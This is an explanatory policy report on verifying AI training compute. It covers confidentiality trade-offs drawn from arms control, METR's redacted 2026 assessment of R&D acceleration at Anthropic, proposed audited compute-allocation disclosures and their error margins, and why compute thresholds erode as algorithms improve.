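Costs can stop the process early. Suppose a proof costs a developer as much as it would gain from appearing 20 percentage points better. The developers at 95, 85 and 70 percent still publish. The developer at 50 would gain only 15 points over 35, the average for silent developers, so it stays silent, and customers can't distinguish it from the one at 20. If the cost falls by half, the developer at 50 publishes too. For an AI company, the test fee may be the smallest part of the cost, since a proof could also give competitors clues about how it trains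 its models.

The audience also has to know how to interpret a company's silence. While a test is new, a developer may stay silent because its chips don't support the test, and outsiders can't tell whether that is the reason or the developer has something to hide. Most people who use a chatbot would never notice that a certificate was missing. Audiences may also disagree about which figures are good. A large training compute total might please investors and worry regulators, so a company that doesn't publish its total could be hiding a high number or a low one.

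The example is still partly hypothetical. To prove what share of its chip-hours it has reported, a developer would have to prove that it has no undeclared chips, and no available test can do that. For now, unraveling could work only for narrower claims, such as the number of chips at a known site. A legal duty to disclose matters more wherever unraveling fails.

### Proving one fact and keeping the rest

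Meta published the parameter count, training tokens and GPU-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, so anyone can estimate its training compute. To enforce a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, a regulator only needs to know whether a model's training compute exceeds it. Some proposed workload verification tools would report only that, as a "pass" or "fail", and security features in chips could eventually do something similar. If such a tool worked reliably, a regulator could stop asking companies for the underlying figures and still enforce the threshold.

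A regulator that receives only a "pass" would lose the ability to answer other questions, though. An itemized report lets it recalculate the total if the counting rules change, for instance to include a teacher model's compute. A "pass" under one counting rule doesn't show whether the company would pass under another, and a "pass" at 10^26 is little help if the legislature later lowers the threshold to 10^25.

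A company that wrongly fails a narrow test will have to open its records to show what went wrong. These tests are therefore most useful as a first step, with the auditor getting wider access if a result looks bad.

Even narrow answers can together reveal a lot. Suppose a model's total is somewhere between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP. Each yes-or-no question about whether it exceeds the midpoint of the remaining range on a logarithmic scale halves that range. Seven answers determine the total to within about 4 percent, much closer than the 30 percent margin that the EU accepts for estimates. A confidentiality rule therefore has to limit both the number and the kind of questions an auditor can ask.

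### Access that reassures can also expose

Research on arms control suggests that better verification tools may be of limited help. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2020) concludes that monitoring is the main obstacle to agreements limiting weapons, even though arms races are expensive for everyone. Monitoring has to reveal enough about a state's arming to show compliance, but not so much that it threatens the state's security, and sometimes no level of access meets both conditions. The evidence comes from Iraq's weapons programs after the Gulf War, the great powers between the world wars and the superpowers during the Cold War.

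The same problem could block an agreement on compute. Suppose two rival states agree to limit the number of chips in their largest data centers. Inspectors could count the chips by walking through the halls, but they would also see where the power lines enter and how the cooling works, which would help anyone planning sabotage. A state might therefore accept the limit but refuse to let the inspectors in.

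A better verification tool makes agreement easier if it reveals the chip count and little else, but one that collects more information of every kind helps spies as much as inspectors. Vaynman examines this risk in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021), an article on emerging technology and arms control. The Belfer Center's announcement of a seminar by Vaynman, *Emerging Technology and the Transparency-Security Tradeoff in Arms Control*, explains that monitoring data can give a rival a military advantage by revealing "other capabilities or targets".

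Power sensors could fall into either category. Hourly readings give a rough idea of how heavily a site is being used. Thousands of readings a second might expose a disguised training run, but might also reveal details of the model's design. A state deciding whether to accept a sensor would need to know how much it reveals beyond the fact being verified, which can't be judged from the sensor's accuracy alone.

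Technology may not be the main obstacle, since better sensors can't make either side willing to accept a deal. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal before it makes sense to ask how to enforce one.

A domestic regulator can ease the trade-off by keeping an audit confidential. Competitors and foreign governments can read anything a company publishes, so Coe and Vaynman's argument applies more to public disclosure than to a confidential audit.

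### What METR saw at Anthropic and what it could publish

At Anthropic's invitation, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026.

METR had unusually broad access. It saw test scores for unreleased models, forecasts for future ones and training compute figures broken down by area. Anthropic's stock market filing does not provide that level of detail. Bot Mutiny's blog post *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff and 15 interviews. METR took no payment, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

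METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR guessed that AI itself accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. It was more confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

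Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and say whether its findings depended on them. It also listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

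METR had given Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and it said of the redacted public version that "the public must rely on our judgment more than we consider ideal". ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work. He also accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speedup would give away commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster, which would make the risks that worried METR worse. He thought Anthropic had made the right call but said it was still weighing the pros and cons.

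McCandlish's argument is plausible, since a competitor who learned what had made Anthropic faster could try to copy it. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's business, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. An outsider can't tell which reason led to a particular redaction. A neutral reviewer who could read the full report could have judged whether each redaction withheld something useful to a competitor, without Anthropic having to publish any more.

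METR's access did let it correct a public statement. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. It gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought more likely to be too high than too low, but also said the overall figure could plausibly be above two. METR read both versions and calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private one. It concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall, which readers of that report alone could not have discovered.

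The exact speed matters because it bears on Anthropic's own safety commitments. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed a "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. Anthropic also redacted METR's analysis of what might slow progress, so readers can't judge how long the acceleration is likely to last. They also can't safely treat the redactions as bad news, as they would in the unraveling model, because Anthropic would have had reason to redact the analysis whether it showed serious bottlenecks or none.

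Better tools would solve only part of this problem. A verified record of training compute growth could let readers confirm that this growth did not cause the speedup, without revealing how any model works. But no technical test would settle how much of the speedup came from AI. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

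A separate agreement from October gives METR stronger rights to publish. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers of access still need its approval to publish.

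Customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits even to METR. If "architecture" includes the number of parameters, METR could not audit training compute by estimating it from the model, and would have to rely on the number of chips, the hours they ran and their utilization.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident inspectors that regulators place in large banks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. But bank inspectors answer to the state, whereas Anthropic chose METR and decided what it may see.

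### What each audience should receive

The auditor's access should change the most when tools improve. The auditor needs permission to use whatever a new test requires, such as meter readings, job logs or an isolated computer on the developer's premises. Once trials show that the test catches disguised violations, the auditor may need fewer of the developer's secrets. Until then, giving up the older forms of access would mean relying on a detection probability that nobody has measured.

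A regulator should ask for more figures as it becomes able to check them. California, New York and Illinois could start with total training compute, which the EU already collects. But any record a regulator holds could leak, and it has little reason to collect raw logs that an auditor can examine on site. It mainly needs itemized totals, the auditor's findings and the right to see more if the two conflict.

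Public disclosure of technical detail should change the least, because better verification doesn't reduce what competitors learn from a published figure. The public does need enough information to judge the audit, including who carried it out, who chose the auditors, what they could see and what the company removed. These facts are little help in training a model. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR's review of part of an earlier Anthropic risk report, is a good precedent. METR says it read five passages missing from the public version, and it tries to mark every conclusion that draws on non-public evidence.

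Simple certified results are an exception. A statement that all of a company's training runs in a given year stayed below 10^26 FLOP would tell the public something useful and competitors very little. Such a statement becomes worth publishing once an auditor can rule out undeclared runs, because until then readers would have to trust the company.

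## How would an audited account of a company's compute work?

In November 2026, the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed that AI companies regularly report how they divide all their compute among uses such as research and serving customers, and that an independent auditor check the figures. The group calls this a verified compute allocation disclosure, or VCAD. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues for the proposal, and *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how a company would carry it out.

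The group favors "pacing", which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI, and wants VCAD for that reason. A company could pace itself by moving compute from research to serving customers, but outsiders could confirm the move only by checking what the chips were doing.

### From job logs to a published split

The company starts by logging every workload and its GPU-hours in a database. Dean and Larsen sort workloads into four types: research and development, external inference (running models for customers), internal inference (running them for the company's own staff and AI agents) and monitoring. Every entry records the kind of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. Research entries also list the code and data sets, while inference entries list the model and the number of tokens. In their sample database, for example, a user called mchen ran a research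 job that took 96,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia GB200 chips.

For inference, the company also logs the text, unless it has promised the customer not to keep it. When the text is missing for that reason, the auditor has to judge the work from the other fields in the log.

Each research entry links to any jobs and AI agents it started, and to any agent that started it. These links matter because people no longer start every job themselves. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Without the links, an auditor might see thousands of small jobs and not realize that they belonged to one project.

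Next, the company converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as "H100-equivalents". The conversion ratio can change the result noticeably. Suppose a company uses 100,000 H100s to serve customers and 100,000 newer chips for research. Research takes 67 percent of the compute if a newer chip counts as two H100s, and 75 percent if it counts as three. Both ratios could be defensible, because a new chip's advantage depends on the task and the number format. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the ratios they use.

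AI tools and human reviewers then classify each workload as capabilities or non-capabilities work. Capabilities work is anything that helps make models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. It includes experimenting with algorithms and data, producing or filtering training data, training better models, and using existing models for any of these purposes.

Finally, the company estimates how much of its compute is idle. This covers spare chips kept to replace broken ones, downtime, and new racks not yet in use. A chip running at 41 percent utilization counts as in use, because VCAD measures hours of use rather than operations. An auditor could compare the claimed idle share with power readings, because an idle chip draws much less electricity than a busy one.

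Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an example of a company before and after pacing:

| Use of compute | Before | After | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% | Research and training that make models more capable |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% | Answers to customers that the company trains on, directly or after rewording them |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% | All other use by customers, through apps, websites or their own software |
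| Safeguard classifiers | 4% | 11% | Models that watch for misuse |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% | Research with minimal effect on capabilities, such as some safety work |
| Idle | 7% | 7% | Chips that are off or not in use |

Dean and Larsen describe the 2 percent as part of serving customers, but the shares add up to 100 only if it is added to the 19 percent. They count it toward capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66 percent before pacing and 20 percent after. They don't list internal inference in a separate row because they divide it between capabilities and safety by purpose.

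The "before" column looks realistic, since Tom's Hardware put training, research and internal use at roughly two thirds or more of Anthropic's compute spending. Anthropic has also published a partial allocation, in which about 6 percent of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, according to The Business Times. In the example, non-capabilities work likewise takes 4 of the 68 points that go to R&D, or about 6 percent.

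A sample week is much weaker evidence than a continuous record, since the company could choose a week that suits it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* says that outside evaluators will monitor such figures. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks that covers the whole period and includes the method, the auditor's unresolved questions and an estimated error rate.

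The disclosure would also describe perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they use. If 10 percent of the compute labeled non-capabilities belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96 percent of the time. At 2 percent, the chance would be 45 percent. Readers would still have to recognize the mistake from a short description.

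Dean and Larsen would first put the disclosure in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible to financial reports or another channel with real liability. That liability would deter false figures far better than California's $1 million maximum fine, and executives who faced it would probably check the numbers carefully themselves. Executives could still lie, employees could still hide work from them, and teams could gradually adapt their work to the measure without intending to deceive.

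### Why the auditor has to count the chips

Lifland divides the audit into two tasks. The auditor has to confirm that the compute it can see is split as reported, and that the company has no other compute.

Suppose a company has chips equal to a million H100s but logs the work of only 900,000. It reports that 15 percent of its compute went to capabilities work, which is 135,000 of the logged chips. If the 100,000 unlogged chips did only capabilities work, the true figure would be 235,000 chips, or 23.5 percent of the total. Checking the log more carefully would not reveal the problem.

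The inventory has to include chips that the company rents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates developers' computing power, distinguishes the capacity a developer uses from the capacity it owns, because some developers rent most of their capacity from other companies. An auditor would therefore need leases and cloud providers' usage records as well as chip counts from the developer's own buildings.

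The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers it possible to verify the amount and allocation of compute now or in the near future. That seems right about the amount if the company cooperates, since invoices, contracts and site visits can establish how many chips it has. But checking the allocation requires judging what each job was for, which chip counts and power meters can't measure.

### What a 6 percent error would mean

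Dean and Larsen do not think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. A company under a cap would have a strong incentive to make its research look smaller, and an audit that works well when little is at stake might then fail. They argue that additional auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent, even under significant pressure.

The 6 percent figure rests on their argument about how well those measures would work. They did not measure it in a trial, and no company has tested the scheme. The version on the AI Futures Project's blog, also titled *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), says that they published quickly because of the urgency and are not very confident in any given detail. A trial in which one team tried to mislead the auditors would provide much better evidence.

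If the 6 percent means six points of a company's total compute, it would affect a cap on capabilities work as follows:

| Cap | True share could be as high as | Excess over the cap | Highest reported share that guarantees compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 21% | 40% | 9% |
| 20% | 26% | 30% | 14% |

An error of this size would not hide whether a company had made a large change. If the company in the example reported cutting its capabilities share from 66 to 15 percent but actually cut it to 21 percent, the share would have fallen by 68 percent rather than the claimed 77 percent.

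The same error matters more when comparing competitors. Two companies of equal size could both report 15 percent while one did 40 percent more capabilities work than the other. A regulator could keep both within the cap by rejecting any reported share above 9 percent, but an honest company would then lose two fifths of the research compute the policy meant to allow. The gap between competitors would also remain, since two companies that both reported 9 percent could have true shares of 9 and 15 percent.

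Unlogged chips alone could use up the whole margin. If the reported share for capabilities work is 15 percent, but unlogged chips make up about 7 percent of the company's total and all do capabilities work, the true share is 21 percent. Even with no other mistakes, the auditor would have to account for at least 93 percent of the chips.

### What counts as capabilities work?

Dean and Larsen admit that capabilities work is hard to define precisely. They think the exact definition matters little as long as companies can't use supposedly non-capabilities compute to make their models much more capable.

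Westover and Sheffield (2026) try to draw that line in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They want a definition under which cutting capabilities work would slow AI progress substantially, even if companies adjusted or relabeled their activities. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

Counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet all these aims, but Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower definition. Their reasons are that it lets companies use the rest of their compute for safety, and that giving outsiders access to models spreads power and information about what the models can do. In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities than let work that speeds up AI progress escape the cap. They consider activities that use little compute negligible.

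If auditors found the definition too hard to apply, Westover and Sheffield would consider removing the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both. That would make the audit easier, but removing the safety exemption would have a serious drawback. In the "after" example, counting all non-capabilities R&D as capabilities would raise the total from 20 to 31 percent. Under a 20 percent cap, every hour of safety research would then leave an hour less for making models more capable, so a company in a close race might cut safety research.

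Companies already distinguish safety work from capability work in different ways. Anthropic counted work as capability work if it served both purposes equally, and called its figures conservative for that reason. Dean and Larsen's definition is stricter because it counts any work that has a positive effect on capabilities. A project that was mostly about safety but also made the model a little more useful would be capability work under their definition and presumably safety work under Anthropic's.

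Auditors could easily apply either definition to the clearest cases, such as a large pre-training run or a customer's conversation with a chatbot. Other work is harder to classify. For example, the same set of programming problems can both test whether a model writes secure code and train it to write better code. One entry in Dean and Larsen's sample database lists a script called "evals.py", which suggests testing, and a data set called "rl-envs-v2", which suggests reinforcement learning. To classify that job, the auditor would have to read the code and find out what the company did with the results.

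If two auditors disagreed about half of the 11 percent that goes to non-capabilities R&D in the "after" example, their totals would differ by 5.5 points, nearly as much as the 6 percent error. Several auditors could independently classify the same few hundred jobs to measure how often they agree. This test would be cheap compared with the rest of the audit, and a regulator should see the results before enforcing a cap.

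### Would auditors get enough access?

A VCAD auditor would need the full job log, the code behind selected entries and the freedom to question the people who wrote it. Outside evaluators don't always get that much access. In November, OpenAI announced that staff from four organizations would become "embedded assessors". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said only two of them seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal Slack messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

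Auditors also depend on the companies for future work. METR's Rif Saurous told a California Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to maintain good relationships with AI companies, as Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports. An expert panel that advised California's governor recommended in November that the state license auditors and consider assigning their audits. State assignment would be especially valuable for VCAD, because an auditor who wanted to be hired again would have many small chances to accept classifications that favor the company.

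The panel also wants developers to disclose how much compute they use to automate AI development. VCAD's public categories would not show this separately, but its logs could supply the figure because they link internal model use to the research jobs those models launched.

### Objections to caps

A company could disclose its compute without accepting a cap, and many objections apply only to the cap. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) grants that limits on inputs such as compute are easy to measure and agree on, but says they seem "fairly easy to game". He would combine them with safety standards that companies must meet before developing further, and with limits on how much progress they may make at a time.

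Lifland argues that rules based on safeguards also need VCAD, because a company could ignore a safeguard on chips that nobody monitors. This is a strong argument for a complete inventory and log, but a weaker one for classifying every research job. A regulator that approves large training runs has to know that no unapproved run is taking place, but it doesn't need to know how much compute went to safety research.

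Other proposals would measure results. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier post, considers limiting the capabilities of new models, or letting companies do AI research only with models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. It calls all of its options imperfect proxies for lowering risk. According to thezvi's *AI #196*, OpenAI has proposed using perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text (lower is better). Measuring results could detect progress from better algorithms even if research compute stayed the same, but only after the company had made that progress.

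The disagreement about whether to slow down at all is deeper. The VCAD proposal gives a rough estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a very rapid acceleration once AI carries out AI research, by about a year. It says a year would most likely not be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and proposes using the time to put a more lasting policy in place.

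In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues propose moving resources out of the riskiest research only after automated AI research has passed a set risk threshold. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh the harm, partly because governments might regulate badly. The report behind their article, from the think tank Institute for Progress, proposes using the resources to spread existing AI or make further automation safer. But they too want governments and the public to see more of what happens inside AI companies, and they recommend faster work on verification tools. Disclosure could therefore begin before anyone settles the argument about caps.

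ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that limiting US companies' compute would shrink their lead over Chinese companies but probably not eliminate it, despite a common worry that Chinese companies would overtake them. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow US companies so closely. Each step up in capability also takes several times as much compute, so giving up a large share of compute would reduce the lead less than one might expect. The estimate depends on how much Chinese developers learn from US models, which is hard for outsiders to measure.

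Companies that agreed on a cap among themselves might also break US antitrust law. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat such a deal as an agreement between competitors to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing exemptions offer only partial protection. This risk would be lower for a company that published its own allocation or followed a cap set by law.

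### A share of compute or a total for one model

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP applies to the operations behind one model, so a company could use 64 percent of its compute on thousands of experiments without any of them coming near the threshold. VCAD would show that compute use because it covers all of a company's work over two weeks. This matters if better algorithms from small experiments drive much of the progress. Lifland warns that delaying only large training runs would let unused software improvements build up and cause a sudden jump when the runs resumed.

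VCAD is much less suited to finding a single large run. For a company with a million H100s, an error of six percentage points is 60,000 chips. At the 41 percent utilization assumed for Llama, those chips could perform about 1.9 × 10^26 operations in 90 days. So even if the audit worked as well as Dean and Larsen hope, it could miss a training run that used almost twice as much compute as the state thresholds.

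A regulator also needs to know which model to test. A model's training compute is a rough guide, as Heim and Koessler argue, but the share of a company's compute that goes to capabilities is not. That share can also be misleading for small companies. A start-up with 500 H100s might use nearly all of them for research and still be unable to reach 10^25 FLOP in a year, so a cap on the share would need a minimum company size.

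The same logs could support both kinds of rule with small changes. Dean and Larsen's research entries record chips and hours but have no field for the model or for utilization. With those two fields, an auditor could total the jobs behind each model and estimate its training compute by the hardware method.

A cap on the share also lets the total amount grow. Anthropic's spending on compute in the first half of 2026 was 3.8 times its spending in the first half of 2025. If a company's computing capacity grew that much in a year, 15 percent of its capacity at the end of the year would equal about 58 percent of its capacity at the start, not far below the 66 percent that the company in the example used before pacing.

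## Why does a compute rule weaken as chips and algorithms improve?

A compute rule can become less effective even if the law, the auditors and their tools stay the same. As budgets grow, a fixed threshold covers more models, and as algorithms improve, developers can stay below it and still build models as capable as those that once exceeded it. States may also have less time to respond to a violation. If rival states pause AI development but keep installing chips, then the longer the pause lasts, the faster a state that secretly resumes work will catch up.

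### More models above the threshold

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model with an estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP. It projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and 235 by 2030 if current trends continue, with low and high scenarios of 61 and 528 for 2030. These figures include only notable models, such as those that set records or attract many citations. Versions built on the same training run, such as DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, count as one model.

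The main projection assumes that the compute for the largest training run keeps growing by a factor of 4.6 a year. Epoch AI estimates that Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, so the largest run two years later would take about 9.7 × 10^27 FLOP. The 10^26 threshold in the three state laws would then have dropped from 22 percent of the largest run to 1 percent.

More models also mean more work for auditors. The projection adds about 200 models from 2027 to 2030, or nearly 70 a year. A regulator that can audit ten a year would audit about 15 percent of them. In the earlier example of a company with $100 million to gain, that rate deters violations if an audit has a 50 percent chance of catching one, but not if the chance is 25 percent.

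The EU's lower threshold had this problem sooner. By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that it could not confidently rule out. One of the 33, Llama 3.1 405B, used about a twelfth of Grok-3's compute. By then, the AI Act's presumption that any model above 10^25 FLOP is as capable as the most advanced models was already doubtful.

### Equal capability below the threshold

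Algorithmic efficiency is a measure of how much compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. It improves when researchers find better model designs and training methods. If it improves threefold a year, a developer can match a 10^26 FLOP model two years later with:

10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

With a sixfold improvement each year, the developer needs only:

10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP

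The new model is just above the EU threshold in the first case and well below it in the second. California, New York and Illinois would not cover it in either case. At Heim and Koessler's 2024 prices, the cost of training would fall from about $70 million to $8 million in the first case and $2 million in the second, so many more developers could afford it.

The rate at which algorithms improve is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites an estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold improvement a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months, or 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year.

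The sixfold figure comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks (standard tests) to place all the models on one scale of capability, *C*. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute, *F*:

C = k log F + b

Here *k* is the effect of more compute and *b* is the quality of the algorithms. To separate the two, the researchers estimated *k* within three families of Meta's Llama models, since the models in each family shared the same algorithms and data. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six.

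The three families give very different values of *k*, with estimates ranging from no improvement to 50-fold a year. The highest estimates come from Llama 3.1, and the researchers are suspicious of them. A regulator could reasonably plan for a rate between twofold and sixfold a year, but the true rate could fall outside that range.

Prices for a fixed capability have fallen much faster, by 9 to 900 times a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* attributes the difference to better hardware, pricing decisions and extra training that makes a model cheaper to run. Price declines would therefore be a poor guide to how fast a training threshold becomes outdated.

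A single annual rate may also be misleading. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates a total efficiency gain of about 3,360-fold over roughly a decade, compared with 22,000-fold in earlier work, and finds that the gain depends strongly on scale. For a tiny model trained with 10^16 FLOP, it could be only 20-fold. Most of the progress came from two changes, the larger of which was the switch from the older LSTM network design to the transformer used in today's language models. On a logarithmic scale, that switch made up 72 percent of the gain at 2023 levels of compute.

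If progress comes in jumps, a threshold that falls by a fixed percentage each year will be too low most of the time and far too high after a big discovery. Ho and colleagues tested whether benchmark scores could reveal a sudden acceleration. In simulated data, their method detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two to three months under realistic conditions. But it also falsely detected an acceleration in an average of 38 percent of the simulations that had none, so a regulator could treat a detection only as a reason to look more closely.

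### Fewer chips to find

Efficiency gains make a training run cheaper and easier to hide. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares their effect to having more hardware. Inspectors who count 5,000 chips at a site two years in a row will see no change, but with a sixfold efficiency gain, the site could do in the second year what took 30,000 chips in the first.

The table shows what a developer would need to match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today. It assumes a 90-day run on H100s at Llama's 41 percent utilization. It also assumes that the developer has 100,000 chips and that the auditor checks 50 of them at random with a tool that never misses a violation.

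| | Today | In two years, at 3x a year | In two years, at 6x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 10^26 FLOP | 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Chips used | 31,700 | 3,500 | 880 |
| Power for the chips | 22 MW | 2.5 MW | 0.6 MW |
| Chance that the auditor finds the run | Nearly 100% | 83% | 36% |

The auditor's tool works as well as before, but it is less likely to detect the run because there are fewer chips to find. Baker and colleagues designed their layers of verification for projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so a run on 880 chips would be too small for those layers. The run would use only slightly more than the 760 H100s at which the BIS rule on remote access begins to apply.

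Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, makes runs even harder to find. Scher and Thiergart expect that if states banned large training runs, violators would try to hide them by spreading the work widely. They also expect that sites with around 5,000 chips each could carry out a large run together. Seven such sites could complete 10^26 FLOP in 90 days at Llama's utilization, if slow connections between them caused no delay. Two years later, with threefold yearly gains, one of the seven could build an equally capable model in about nine weeks.

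States might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centers. This monitoring would be expensive and would cover many of the universities and ordinary companies that a high threshold is meant to exempt.

### Compute that moves out of pre-training

Since late 2024, every model that advanced the frontier in Ho and colleagues' data has been a reasoning model, which uses extra compute to work through a problem before it answers. Developers usually train these models with a lot of reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart's proposals focus on pre-training, but they warn that future agreements may have to cover later training or inference instead.

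Current laws include reinforcement learning in training compute, but it is easy to miscount. The usual factor of six operations per parameter per token applies when the model learns from every token it processes. In reinforcement learning, a model might generate ten answers of equal length and learn from only one. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, so the model performs about 26 operations per parameter for every token it learns from (10 × 2 + 6). An auditor who applied the factor of six only to the tokens the model learned from would count less than a quarter of the compute.

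The thresholds do not count inference compute, which a finished model uses to answer users. A model below the threshold can therefore perform better after release by working longer on each problem. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that developers can cut inference compute about tenfold by using 10 to 100 times as much compute for training. If the reverse also holds, a developer could train with a tenth of the compute and compensate with three to ten times as much inference compute.

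This shift also makes outside estimates less reliable. When a developer publishes no details, Epoch AI often infers training compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Epoch AI did not use the method for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3, because the extra inference raises their scores. It also made an exception for Gemini 2.0 Pro, because a newer model with better algorithms would seem to have used more compute than it had. The method therefore works worst for the newest models, which is a particular problem for the three states that collect no compute figures.

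### How a pause shortens the response window

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models an agreement between two countries to pause frontier AI development. The leading country is six months ahead. During the pause, both countries stop making their models more capable but continue safety research. They also keep installing chips, so their compute doubles every six months. Extra compute has diminishing returns in Gan's model, so their research capacity doubles only once a year.

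Suppose the follower secretly resumes development at the start of the pause. At first, 81 percent of its progress comes from adopting what the leader has already worked out, and the rest comes from its own research. As it gets closer, there is less left to adopt, so it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up with the paused leader. Those 12 months are the response window. A year into the pause, the gap between the two countries is the same, but the follower has twice the research capacity and would need only 8.6 months.

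Gan treats the discovery of a breakout (a secret advance) as a random event. With a monitoring intensity of *m* findings a month, the probability of discovering a breakout within a window of *w* months is:

1 − e^(−mw)

Each outcome has an assumed value for a country. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5, a breakout that succeeds is worth 3.2 to the country that attempts it, and an open race is worth 1.0 to each side. If the other country discovers the breakout in time, it restarts its own program and both are back in a race. A country therefore compares a certain 2.5 with a gamble between 3.2 and 1.0. It complies if the chance of discovery is at least 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent, which requires:

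m ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) / w ≈ 0.383 / w

For a 12-month window, deterrence requires 0.032 findings a month, or one every 31 months on average. For a 6.89-month window, it requires 0.056 a month. This is the same kind of condition that applied to a company facing audits, except that the required rate rises as the window shrinks.

There is also an upper limit, because neither country will spend more on monitoring than it gains from the agreement. The gain is 2.5 − 1.0 = 1.5. Gan sets the cost at 27 for each unit of *m*, so both countries will accept monitoring only if:

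m ≤ 1.5 / 27 ≈ 0.056

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed | Cost to each country (gain is 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 0.86 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.01 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.044 | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 1.80 |

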